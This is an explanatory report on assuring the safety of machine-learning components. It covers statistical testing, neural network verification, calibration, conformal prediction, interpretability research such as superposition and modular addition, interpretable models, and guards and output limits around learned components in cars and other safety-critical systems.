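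Consecutive video frames are not independent, because each looks much like the last. At 30 frames per second, a camera records 30,000 frames in less than 17 minutes, but that much footage of one street would not prove that a network misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 10,000. Engineers can count separate scenes instead, but collecting 30,000 of them takes far more work.

Marking the results is also laborious. Adelard notes that a person usually has to define the right answer for each test case in advance or review the output afterwards, because the component does a task that no conventional program can. People make mistakes when they do this. If 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, a test set of 30,000 images contains about 30 wrong labels, ten times the number of errors expected from a component that fails once in 10,000 images.

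The component often changes as well, and retraining it or replacing its camera can make the old results invalid.

The assumption about conditions is the hardest to meet. The IET advises using an AI system only in environments and contexts where engineers have validated it, but an average over many conditions can hide a bad result in one. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, trained an object detector on street photographs and sorted 10,000 other images by weather and time of day. Overall, the detector found 16,101 of 24,650 people, or 65 per cent. With so many cases, chance variation in that figure is only about half a percentage point either way.

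| Conditions | People in the images | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 58% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 23% |

A 95 per cent interval for the foggy result (5 people out of 22) runs from about 8 to 45 per cent. The drop is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain, and even more uncertain if several of the 22 people appear in the same photograph.

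Herd and colleagues propose keeping a separate estimate for each set of conditions. They add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count, so that 5 successes out of 22 become 6 out of 24, or 25 per cent. The test images included only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. Their method estimates a 1 in 3 chance of detection, with very high uncertainty, which is more sensible than concluding firmly that the detector never sees trucks in fog.

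The method works only if the conditions are recorded correctly. When the researchers deliberately labelled some clear-day results as foggy dawn, even a small share of mislabelled results visibly raised the estimate for foggy dawn. The method also cannot separate conditions that nobody recorded. If the detector is less reliable at detecting people in dark coats, sorting the results by weather will not reveal it.

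### Proving that a network never does something

A test checks one input at a time, whereas a proof can cover every input in a region. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a description of the region and a forbidden output, and searches the region for an input that produces that output. It may prove that no such input exists, or it may find a counterexample that engineers can run themselves.

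A tiny network shows the method. It has one input $x$ between 0 and 1, and two hidden units that return zero whenever their sum is negative:

$h_1 = \max(0,\, 2x-1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, 1-2x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$

The verifier tries to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. It first works out the range of each unit. Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove the property because it allows both units to reach 1 at once, which cannot happen for any single value of $x$. The verifier therefore splits the region at $x = 0.5$. For $x$ up to 0.5, $h_1$ is 0 and $y$ is at most 1. For $x$ above 0.5, $h_2$ is 0 and $y$ is again at most 1. Together these cases prove the property for every value of $x$, which testing could not do because there are infinitely many values.

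Splitting takes much more computation in larger networks, because each unit that might be on or off can double the number of cases. With 300 such units, there could be up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. Practical tools reduce the number of splits by calculating tighter bounds.

The standard example for proofs about neural networks is an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In this version, 45 small networks, each with 300 hidden units, replace a large table of advice. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five options, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the option with the lowest score becomes the advice. One property requires that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score when another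 aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone at high speed.

Engineers can write this property down because each input is a physical quantity with a known meaning. But the proof covers only the network's calculation. If a sensor reports the wrong distance, the network may give advice that is correct for that distance rather than the real one.

### What verifiers can handle now

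Researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, with 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools for the following year. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast calculation of bounds on a graphics processor with the kind of splitting described above.

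The 2026 problems still included ACAS Xu, whose networks have about 13,000 weights each, but also VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, and vision transformers, a newer design for processing images. Size alone therefore no longer keeps a network out of the competition. But inclusion shows only that someone has put a question about the network into a form that verifiers accept, and a tool can still run out of time without answering it. The participants also propose many of the problems and vote on which ones count towards the main ranking, so the list is not a random sample of what industry needs.

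For image classifiers, the usual property to prove is local robustness. A network is locally robust around a photograph if it gives the same answer for every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small number $\epsilon$. This directly checks for imperceptible alterations that can fool the network. If each pixel of a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels can stay the same or move one level up or down, there are $3^{10{,}000}$ possible images, or about $10^{4{,}771}$, which is far too many to test individually. But these images are all nearly identical to one photograph, so a proof that covers them doesn't establish how the network will classify a pedestrian in a different photograph.

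Computing time also limits the number of photographs that can be checked. The competition allows six hours for each set of problems, or 3.6 minutes per photograph for a set of 100. Robustness can even be unhelpful. If the network misses the cyclist in the original image, a proof of robustness shows that it will also miss the cyclist in all the near copies.

Proving that a network detects pedestrians would require a formula, written in terms of pixel values, that separates images containing a pedestrian from all others, and nobody can write one. Engineers could use a second network to generate or recognise the relevant images, but they would then need to know whether that network was right. Bloomfield and Rushby regard proposals for AI with guaranteed safety as speculative.

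Proof is more useful for narrower questions. A new specification language, which the competition adopted in 2026, can describe several networks in one property. In principle, an engineer could use it to ask whether a retrained network agrees with the old one for every input in a region. That would address some of the worry about retraining.

A proof also depends on whether the verifier is correct and how the computer does arithmetic. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Earlier competition rules allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could produce a counterexample, and both could count as correct. The organisers tightened the rules in 2026, but Ladner and colleagues accept that borderline cases may still depend on the software and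 hardware that run the network. A car maker would need to repeat the check on the calculation the car performs.

### Confidence scores and calibration

Many networks return a score between 0 and 1 with each answer. A network is calibrated if these scores match its success rate, so that it is right 90 per cent of the time when it gives a score of 0.9. To measure this, engineers sort answers into groups with similar scores. For each group $b$ they compare the average score, $\text{conf}_b$, with the share of correct answers, $\text{acc}_b$. The expected calibration error is the average difference, weighted by the number of answers $n_b$ in each group out of a total of $N$:

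$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \dfrac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$

For example, a network gives 600 answers with scores near 0.95, and 540 of them (90 per cent) are correct. It gives another 400 with scores near 0.7, and 280 of them (70 per cent) are correct. The error is $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.03$.

A low calibration error does not make the scores useful for picking out wrong answers. A network that gives every answer a score of 0.9 and is right 90 per cent of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its right and wrong answers all have the same score. An object detector has the further problem that it scores only the objects it reports, so a pedestrian it overlooks completely has no score.

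Engineers can often improve calibration without retraining by adjusting the temperature $T$ from the formula for language models. In the earlier example with two candidates, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the first candidate's probability from 73 to 62 per cent without changing the order of the candidates. Engineers choose the temperature that best fits a set of held-out examples, so the adjustment may no longer be right if conditions change.

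Adelard warns against treating any confidence value as a probability or using it in reliability calculations. Some components learn to produce the value during training, some derive it from the strength of an output signal, and others from how stable the output is when the input changes slightly. Adelard sees little evidence that any of these corresponds to the chance of a correct answer. The warning is good advice for a raw score, but it is stricter than necessary if engineers have measured calibration under the conditions of use. That measurement is itself a test and requires as much data as any other. To support reading a score of 0.9999 as at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, engineers would need about 30,000 answers with that score, all correct.

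A language model's probabilities apply to the next token, not to the truth of the answer. If asked whether a valve is open, a model might split its probability between "Yes", "Open" and "It is", so each looks doubtful even though they all mean the same thing. It could also give a very high probability to a false statement that was common in its training text. Users can ask the model how sure it is, but the reply is also generated text. Adelard notes that such models produce plausible but wrong statements with apparent confidence, and that developers cannot in general eliminate this. Measuring calibration takes many questions with known answers, and a person usually has to judge the replies if they are free text.

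### Disagreement and unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to train several networks, called an ensemble, for the same task and check whether they agree. This makes some use of underspecification. The two braking networks returned 0.3 and 0.8 for the lorry with broken brake lights, and that disagreement could warn the car that the training data did not determine the answer.

Agreement between the networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both can make the same mistake. If the second network had ended up with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, it would have returned 0.2 for the lorry, and both networks would have failed to brake.

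Engineers can instead check whether an input resembles the training data. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, tried this in a simulated convoy of cars that used a network to read speed-limit signs. They used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the colour values in a new image were from those in the training images. For two equally long lists of numbers, this distance is the average gap between matching entries once both lists are sorted. If the training values are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and the new ones are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the distance is 0.3.

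To decide whether a distance is unusually large, the method draws many random samples from the known data and counts how many are at least as far away as the new image. If fewer than 1 per cent are, the system treats the image as unfamiliar and the car switches to a simpler form of cruise control. A 1 per cent threshold also flags about 1 familiar image in 100. At 30 camera frames per second, that would cause a false alarm about every three seconds on average, unless the system waited for several flagged frames in a row.

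Colour values are also a crude measure of familiarity. Shuffling all the pixels in a photograph leaves its colour values unchanged, so a check based on them alone could miss a strange object in ordinary light. Other methods compare values from inside the network, which can reflect shapes as well as colours. But networks can handle unfamiliar inputs correctly and make mistakes on familiar ones. Adelard advises against relying heavily on these detectors at present. They depend on training data that match the conditions of use, which is the assumption they are supposed to check, and some make the network less accurate.

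Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, use information from outside the network to assess an obstacle detector for automated valet parking. Their system measures conditions such as rain, fog and lighting while the car is moving. It combines these measurements with evidence about the data and the network to estimate how likely the detector is to work, and how uncertain that estimate is. The estimate could therefore account for fog at dawn even when the detector's own confidence score does not.

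The boundaries of safe conditions still need checking. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refined theirs with rules learned from simulations. If fog is measured in the same units there as elsewhere in their paper, one pair of rules for a fairly fast car in heavy rain accepts visibility up to about 2,600 metres and rejects anything clearer. An engineer should want to know why clearer air would be less safe before using such a rule.

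### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Engineers set aside $n$ labelled examples that played no part in training. For each example they calculate

$s = 1 - (\text{the network's score for the correct label})$

so that a high value means the network did badly. They sort these values from lowest to highest and, for 95 per cent coverage, take the one in position $0.95(n+1)$, rounded up, as a threshold. In use, the component returns every label whose own value of $s$ does not exceed the threshold. A clear image might give the set "pedestrian", and a blurred one "pedestrian or cyclist".

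With 99 examples, the threshold is the 95th lowest value. If a new image comes from the same source as the other 99, the value for its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the set contains the correct label. This holds for any network, although a poor one will produce sets too large to be useful.

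The guarantee covers the average over all images. If a tenth of the scenes are at night, coverage of 98 per cent by day and 68 per cent by night satisfies it:

$0.9 \times 98\% + 0.1 \times 68\% = 95\%$

At night, the set then leaves out the right answer almost one time in three. If half the scenes were at night, overall coverage would drop to 83 per cent with the same network and threshold.

Engineers can set a separate threshold for night scenes if they have enough labelled examples. For 95 per cent coverage they need at least 19, because with fewer the required position lies beyond the end of the list and the method must return every possible label. To guarantee at most one miss in 10,000, they need at least 9,999 examples for each condition they treat separately. The 10,000 street images that Herd and colleagues used contained only 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk.

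## Why is the reason for an AI decision so hard for people to follow?

Bloomfield and Rushby's argument about design reviews implies that a safety engineer who understood why a network behaves as it does would need fewer tests. But even an expert can rarely work out from a network's weights why it made a vehicle brake for one image and not for the next.

### Secrecy, training and real opacity

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three obstacles to understanding an algorithm's decisions in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). A company may keep its algorithm secret. The people affected may not know how to read code. Or the algorithm may work in a way that doesn't fit human reasoning, because it adjusts a huge number of quantities at once to reduce an error.

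These obstacles need different remedies. COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is hard to examine because its vendor treats the formula as a trade secret. A court could order the vendor to disclose it, and a judge who cannot read code could hire an expert. Neither remedy would help with VGG-16, the image classifier with 138 million weights from the verification competition. Its weights are free to download and many specialists know its design well, yet they cannot fully explain why it labels a particular photograph as it does.

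Safety engineers are mainly concerned with the opacity that remains even when an expert has all of a model's weights. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) reports that, as a result, engineers often cannot easily trace how a learned component reached a decision, which makes its malfunctions hard to interpret.

### Too many steps, and no summary of them

VGG-16 does about 15 billion multiplications to classify one image. A person doing one per second, day and night, would need about 475 years. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, observes that there are far too many calculations to follow and that they have no easily understood meaning.

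The lack of meaning in a network's steps is a bigger problem than their number. A payroll program may also perform billions of steps, but its programmer can summarise a million of them as "add up the overtime", because someone wrote that part of the program to do that. A network's steps come from training, without anyone choosing a purpose for them, so a reader has to work out the summary, and there may not be a short one.

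### Several meanings in one unit

A network would be easier to understand if each unit stood for one feature, meaning a property of the input that the network responds to. One unit would give a high value for wheels and another for brake lights. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that such units seem to be rare in large language models. It proposes that networks use superposition, which means storing more features than they have units by giving each feature its own combination of values across several units.

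Researchers trained tiny networks to pass five features through two units and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of the examples, the network kept four. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

To see how this works, treat the values of the two units as coordinates on a sheet of paper. Each feature is an arrow of length 1, and neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart. The network reads a feature by measuring how far the stored point lies along its arrow. If only feature A is present, A reads 1, but its neighbours B and E also read 0.31, which is the cosine of 72 degrees. A filter can remove these false readings by subtracting 0.31 from everything and setting negative results to zero. This simplified version shows what happens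 when two features are present:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A present, reading | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| After the filter | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C present, reading | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| After the filter | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A and C are both present, the network misses them and outputs B, which is absent. Superposition is therefore useful only if features rarely occur together.

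It also makes individual units ambiguous. If the arrow for A points along the first unit's axis, that unit has the value 0.31 when either B or E is present, so a person looking at that unit alone cannot tell which feature the network detected. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single unit that responds to city names, date formats, pieces of program code and proper names. Some sharing is unavoidable when a network has more features than units, because it cannot give each feature its own unit (*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, 2026).

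Rare features are good candidates for sharing units in a network, because they seldom occur at the same time. This is a problem for safety, since many hazards are rare. Training treats a feature as important only insofar as it affects the error measure, so the feature for a horse on a motorway may have to share units with unrelated features unless engineers give such scenes extra weight.

Superposition may also contribute to the sudden changes in output that make networks hard to predict. In the pentagon, an attacker can raise the reading for A by adding a little of B and E. Elhage and colleagues found that their small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples as superposition formed. They are reluctant to say how much of this vulnerability superposition explains in practice, and warn that it is very unclear which of their results apply to real networks.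 The case that superposition makes networks opaque is therefore good but indirect. Superposition occurs in small networks, and it would explain the mixed units researchers see in large ones.

The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) suggests viewing a neural network as a compressed version of a larger network in which each unit stands for a single concept. Researchers have built tools that try to undo this compression in large models.

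### Unfamiliar features and missing reasons

Even a cleanly separated feature may mean nothing to a person. Burrell gives the example of a network that reads handwritten digits. A person might describe an 8 as two closed loops, but the network does not divide the task into recognisable parts such as loops, bars and diagonal lines. Elhage and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that scientists do not initially understand. An engineer who found that feature would have part of the reason for the prediction but no word for it.

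Some older AI programs kept a usable record of their reasons. MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had led to a diagnosis. A neural network has no such list. An engineer can save every intermediate value the network computes, but cannot interpret those numbers.

The two-weight braking network shows that a weight may have no reason behind it. One version relies mainly on brake lights and the other on the growing image, but chance, rather than anything about roads, decided which pair of weights training produced.

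### What people want to know when they ask why

People rarely want a complete list of causes. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and the social sciences and found that explanations are contrastive, so someone who asks why a car braked usually wants to know why it braked rather than carried on. People also expect the causes to be chosen to suit what the listener already knows, so a passenger and a crash investigator need different answers.

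Contrastive questions should be easier to answer. *Explainable AI* (2017) draws on the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that they require only the difference between two cases, not every cause of the event. We can fully explain why the braking network with weights 0.8 and 0.2 stopped the car for the lorry with broken lights by saying that the lorry was growing quickly in the image. Otherwise, the output would have been 0 instead of 0.8, and the car would have carried on.

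A contrastive explanation of a decision names a difference that would have changed it. For a camera network, the smallest such difference may be a change of one grey level in each of a million pixels. "The car braked because these pixels were not slightly darker" may be a true contrastive explanation, but it doesn't help people understand why the car braked. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) deals with this problem, in which a search for a contrastive explanation of a deep network produces an adversarial example. A useful explanation has to use terms that people recognise, such as "because there was a cyclist", and the network may have no single internal value that corresponds to a cyclist.

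### A network that researchers took apart

Researchers have worked out the method that some small networks use. The best-known case is a network that does addition modulo 113, which works like a clock face numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to do these sums. It had 512 units in its main hidden layer and, judging by its published dimensions, about 225,000 weights. The team trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised those pairs but failed on most of the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all of the others right, so it must have learned something more general than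 a list of answers.

The network had learned to turn numbers into rotations. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes a rotation of $ka/113$ full turns. With $k = 14$, and ignoring full turns, 100 becomes an angle of about 140 degrees and 50 becomes about 70 degrees. These add up to about 210 degrees, which is the angle for 37, the remainder when 100 + 50 is divided by 113.

The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle, and combines them using a school formula:

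$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$

It then gives every possible answer $c$ a score of

$\cos\!\big(2\pi k(a+b-c)/113\big)$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer. A single frequency doesn't separate the answers well. For $k = 14$, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores only about 1.4.

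Nanda and colleagues found this method by noticing repeating patterns inside the network. They used a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only six of 56 possible frequencies were prominent in the weights that encode the input numbers, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five. For 433 of the 512 units, a formula with one frequency accounted for more than 85 per cent of the variation in the unit's value.

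The repeating patterns could have been a side effect, so the team also altered the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from its output scores made its error much larger, while keeping only those five cut the error by 70 per cent. This is the most convincing part of the work, because it shows the researchers could predict the effect of a change.

### Why the success is hard to repeat

Later research revised and extended this account. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that very similar networks often learn a different method, and sometimes run several imperfect copies of it side by side. In this method, the network averages the two numbers' positions on the circle instead of adding their angles, as McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). They argue that both methods are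 versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, which combines several rough indications of the answer until one candidate stands out.

Modular addition is simple enough for a child to do on a clock face, but researchers have spent years working out how neural networks do it. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier work still had not fully explained how a network's units combine to give the right answer. They offer a full account for a simpler two-layer network, mainly using addition modulo 23. In their account, each unit gives a noisy signal, and the units together act like a majority vote, which cancels the noise.

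The task was also unusually easy to study, because the researchers knew the correct answer for every input and could run the network on all 12,769 of them. Mathematicians already had the right tool for the pattern, Fourier transforms, but *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that these are specific to modular addition. A pedestrian detector has far too many possible inputs to list, and there is no known formula to compare its calculations with.

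Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual effort, and that larger models use more and larger mechanisms for harder tasks. Even modular addition, the same task, is harder to explain in a large model. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) describes a full understanding of how large language models do it as still challenging. The small network that Nanda and colleagues studied shows that trained weights can contain a method people can understand, but not that every network contains one, or that engineers could find it in time to be useful.

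### Models that people can read

Engineers can avoid much of this work by choosing a model that people can understand. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes this case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace the model.

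In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another model, which produced readable rules from the same data, learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often, but only because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A hospital that used the rule to send such patients home would have denied them that treatment.

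The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern, and they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Testing on held-out patients would not have revealed the problem, because the ones with asthma had also received intensive care.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), using a model that adds up separate contributions to the risk:

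$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$

Each $f_j$ is a curve for one fact about the patient, such as age, and a small number of $f_{ij}$ terms cover pairs of facts. Doctors can look at every curve. The new model also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but this time people could see and change that term. The readable model was no less accurate here than a random forest, an opaque method that combines many decision trees. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the random forest.

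Rudin thinks simple models are often as accurate as complex ones when the inputs are meaningful quantities in a table. Her example is a short list of rules that uses age, sex and previous offences to predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. She also argues more generally that if many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. The underspecification that worries safety engineers can therefore be useful, because it gives them a choice of models.

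Rudin's argument is much weaker for images. Unlike a patient's age, the brightness of a single pixel means nothing on its own, and nobody has a short list of rules about pixels that finds pedestrians well. Rudin and her collaborators have built networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, with accuracy within a few percentage points of comparable opaque networks. A user can see that the network matched a wing in the photograph to a wing in a training image, but not why it counted them as alike, because ordinary network layers calculate the similarity.

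In a car, engineers can keep the opaque part small by using a neural network for perception and readable rules for deciding when to brake. Even when rules are readable, people need to know the subject to spot a wrong one. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors knew, but they might have missed a wrong rule that sounded plausible.

The philosopher Scott Robbins argues that explanations are redundant, because people who know which considerations are acceptable can write them into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning. Buijsman replies that people can often judge a reason without being able to write the rules. A driving instructor can tell whether a learner braked for a good reason, but could not write down everything that goes into driving well.

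### Are human experts any easier to follow?

Doctors cannot fully explain their decisions either. In a passage that Buijsman quotes, the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Some treatments with a convincing theory behind them turned out to harm patients. London concludes that people should judge AI systems as they judge treatments, by how well they perform in careful trials.

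People often make up reasons for their decisions after the event and sincerely believe them, and no one asks a judge to describe the activity of her neurons. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues therefore argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that it is a double standard to demand more transparency from a machine.

Buijsman objects to London's comparison because aspirin is a treatment, whereas a diagnostic network makes or supports a decision. A doctor who cannot explain how aspirin works can still say why she prescribed it, for example because it had helped patients with similar symptoms, and a colleague can check whether that was a good reason. Buijsman concedes that patients may value a doctor's track record more than her reasons.

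Meeting London's standard takes more than a good test score. A clinical trial that used the pneumonia model to decide who went home could have exposed the asthma problem, but patients might have died before it did. Reading the model revealed the problem without risk to anyone. Trials are also a poor substitute for understanding a model if its permitted failure rate is very low, because they would take far too long.

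A doctor can lose her licence for a careless decision, and she has to answer questions about it from patients, colleagues or a court. Her answers may be incomplete or partly invented, but others can check them against the patient's records and her later decisions. Nobody can hold a network responsible in this way, so the responsibility falls on the people who built it or chose to use it, and they may not know why it gave its answer.

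Human errors also vary more than a network's. Two doctors share some blind spots from their training, but they have seen different patients, so a second opinion often catches a mistake that a second copy of the same network would repeat. If a thousand hospitals use that network, one wrong pattern can affect the same kind of patient in all of them.

AI systems are in some ways easier to examine and correct than people. Investigators can run a fixed network on the same case thousands of times, changing one detail at a time, whereas a doctor who has already seen a case cannot look at it afresh. A repair can reach every copy of the network overnight, although retraining may also introduce the same new error in every hospital that uses it.

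## Why do engineers limit the outputs of a learned component, and how?

Engineers can control the effects of a learned component's outputs even when they cannot explain its behaviour. For example, if a network outputs a target speed of 40 metres per second, a few lines of ordinary code between the network and the accelerator can hold the car to 24. A restriction like this, applied outside the learned component, is an output limit.

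The IET's list of precautions includes, as point (e), a mechanism to keep the output inside the safe boundary of the operation. In the next item, the IET explains that people find it difficult to understand why an AI behaves as it does, "hence the need for point (e)". This reasoning is incomplete, because not knowing why a machine does something is different from knowing that it is dangerous.

### From opacity to limits

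In full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a component could cause serious harm, engineers must show that it will rarely fail dangerously before people rely on it.
2. They can show this by testing the component, by understanding how it works, or by combining the two.
3. Testing alone cannot show that failures are rare enough.
4. Nobody understands a typical learned component well enough to make up the difference.
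5. The safety claim therefore has to rest on something simpler, outside the component, that engineers can both test and understand.

Bloomfield and Rushby make nearly the same argument, concluding that checks on the running system become more important where analysis is difficult or infeasible, as it is for many AI systems.

The strength of the argument that testing alone cannot show a learned component is safe enough depends on the safety target. The argument is weak for a rarely needed function at safety integrity level (SIL) 1, because 29 realistic trials without a failure would be enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that the function meets the target. It is much stronger for a function in constant use at SIL 3, which would need thousands of years of testing.

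Engineers cannot mathematically prove that a network does a task like finding pedestrians correctly, because nobody can write the requirement as a formula. When a proof is possible, it often establishes a property that a limit on the output would guarantee with less work. The verifier in the earlier example had to split a tiny network into cases to prove that its output $y$ never exceeds 1.5, but one line of ordinary code, $\min(y, 1.5)$, guarantees the same for a network of any size.

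Engineers could also choose a model that people can read, though this works better for tables of patient data than for photographs. Or they could avoid machine learning altogether, as Adelard expects them to whenever a conventional program could determine the right output. A program that could check whether a network's answer is right would therefore replace the network, so a guard usually has to check something easier, such as whether the answer is dangerous.

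The argument shows that the safety claim cannot depend on the component, but a suitable guard may not exist. If engineers cannot find anything simpler that prevents the harm, they may have to restrict the component to a less dangerous job or leave it out.

A component's opacity does not by itself determine whether it needs a limit. Engineers who have tested every possible input to a tiny opaque network do not need to guard against surprises. The 1.5-second braking rule is easy to understand, but it still needs a guard at motorway speeds. The IET notes that engineers commonly use the same defensive design in systems without AI.

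Engineers who understand a conventional controller can choose between relying on it and guarding it. If a component is opaque and has too many possible inputs to test, they can only guard it. The IET's inference is sound for the components that most worry safety engineers, but it doesn't imply that a component people understand needs no limits.

### Guarding a component or earning trust in it

Bloomfield and Rushby contrast two approaches to a learned component. In the first, which they call the dependability perspective, engineers assume that the component will sometimes fail and base the safety claim on simpler parts that guard it. Each guard consists of a monitor and the response it triggers. In the second, the trustworthiness perspective, engineers try to justify confidence in the component itself through careful training, fine-tuning, internal restrictions and automated examination.

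Safety cases range from a pure dependability case, which does not rely on the component behaving well, to a pure trustworthiness case, which relies on it entirely. Most real systems fall somewhere between. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that engineers used similar methods years ago to guard against bought-in software of uncertain quality.

A calculation shows why guarding is attractive. Suppose that a learned planner outputs a dangerous speed at most once in 1,000 hours, and that a guard fails to stop at most 1 in 10,000 of these outputs. If the guard's failures have nothing to do with the planner's, the rate at which the car drives at a dangerous speed is at most

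$\dfrac{1}{1{,}000} \times \dfrac{1}{10{,}000} = \dfrac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} \text{ per hour}$

which meets the limit for SIL 3. Testing the whole car for that rate would take 30 million hours without a failure. Testing the parts takes about 3,000 hours for the planner and 30,000 trials for the guard. (The figures are illustrative. With 95 per cent confidence in each part, confidence in the product is at least 90 per cent.)

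The saving depends on the two kinds of failure being unrelated, and on trials that resemble the dangerous outputs the planner produces. Engineers can also read the guard's code, but they can learn little from reading the planner's weights. Bloomfield and Rushby think very strong claims are possible when a guard is so simple and well checked that it may contain no faults.

The same calculation shows why the planner's quality still matters when there is a guard. If the planner produced dangerous speeds ten times as often, the car would also drive at a dangerous speed ten times as often. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, argue that guards in general add to confidence in the main controller, but engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself. The IET likewise warns that an AI may mean a conventional safety system has to act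 more often.

Nuclear power plants deal with this problem with several layers. A control system runs the plant efficiently. If the plant drifts towards the edge of its safe range, a limitation system steps in without stopping it. If that fails, a shutdown system stops the reactor. The safety guarantee depends on the shutdown system. Because an emergency shutdown is disruptive and expensive, the limitation system reduces how often the plant needs one. All three systems use conventional software. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar arrangement for self-driving cars, with a learned safety system between the learned driver and a simple emergency brake.

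The best argument for working on the component itself is that many guards need to perceive their surroundings. A drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace is easy to guard, because conventional navigation can find its position and conventional guidance can turn it back. A car's guard has to locate pedestrians, and may need a neural network to do it. Bloomfield and Rushby call the drone "assuredly guarded", because its guard uses no machine learning, and the car "unassuredly guarded" if its guard relies on a network. They accept that systems like the car need both a guard and work on the component itself.

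Engineers can sometimes change the task instead. An autonomous shuttle bus on an isolated track does not need to recognise cyclists, so a conventional guard may be enough.

### Fixed ranges, interlocks and checked answers

The simplest limit is a fixed range. If $u_{\text{des}}$ is the output of the learned component, the equipment receives

$u_{\text{act}} = \max\big(u_{\min},\ \min(u_{\max},\ u_{\text{des}})\big)$

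Hobbs and colleagues call this hard clamping. With a range of 0 to 100, an output of 60 goes through unchanged, 140 becomes 100 and −5 becomes 0.

Hardware can also enforce limits. Adelard gives the example of a valve that physically cannot open beyond a certain flow rate. An interlock blocks an action unless some condition holds, for instance by cutting power to a robot arm whenever its cage door is open. A software fault cannot remove a solid stop or a fence.

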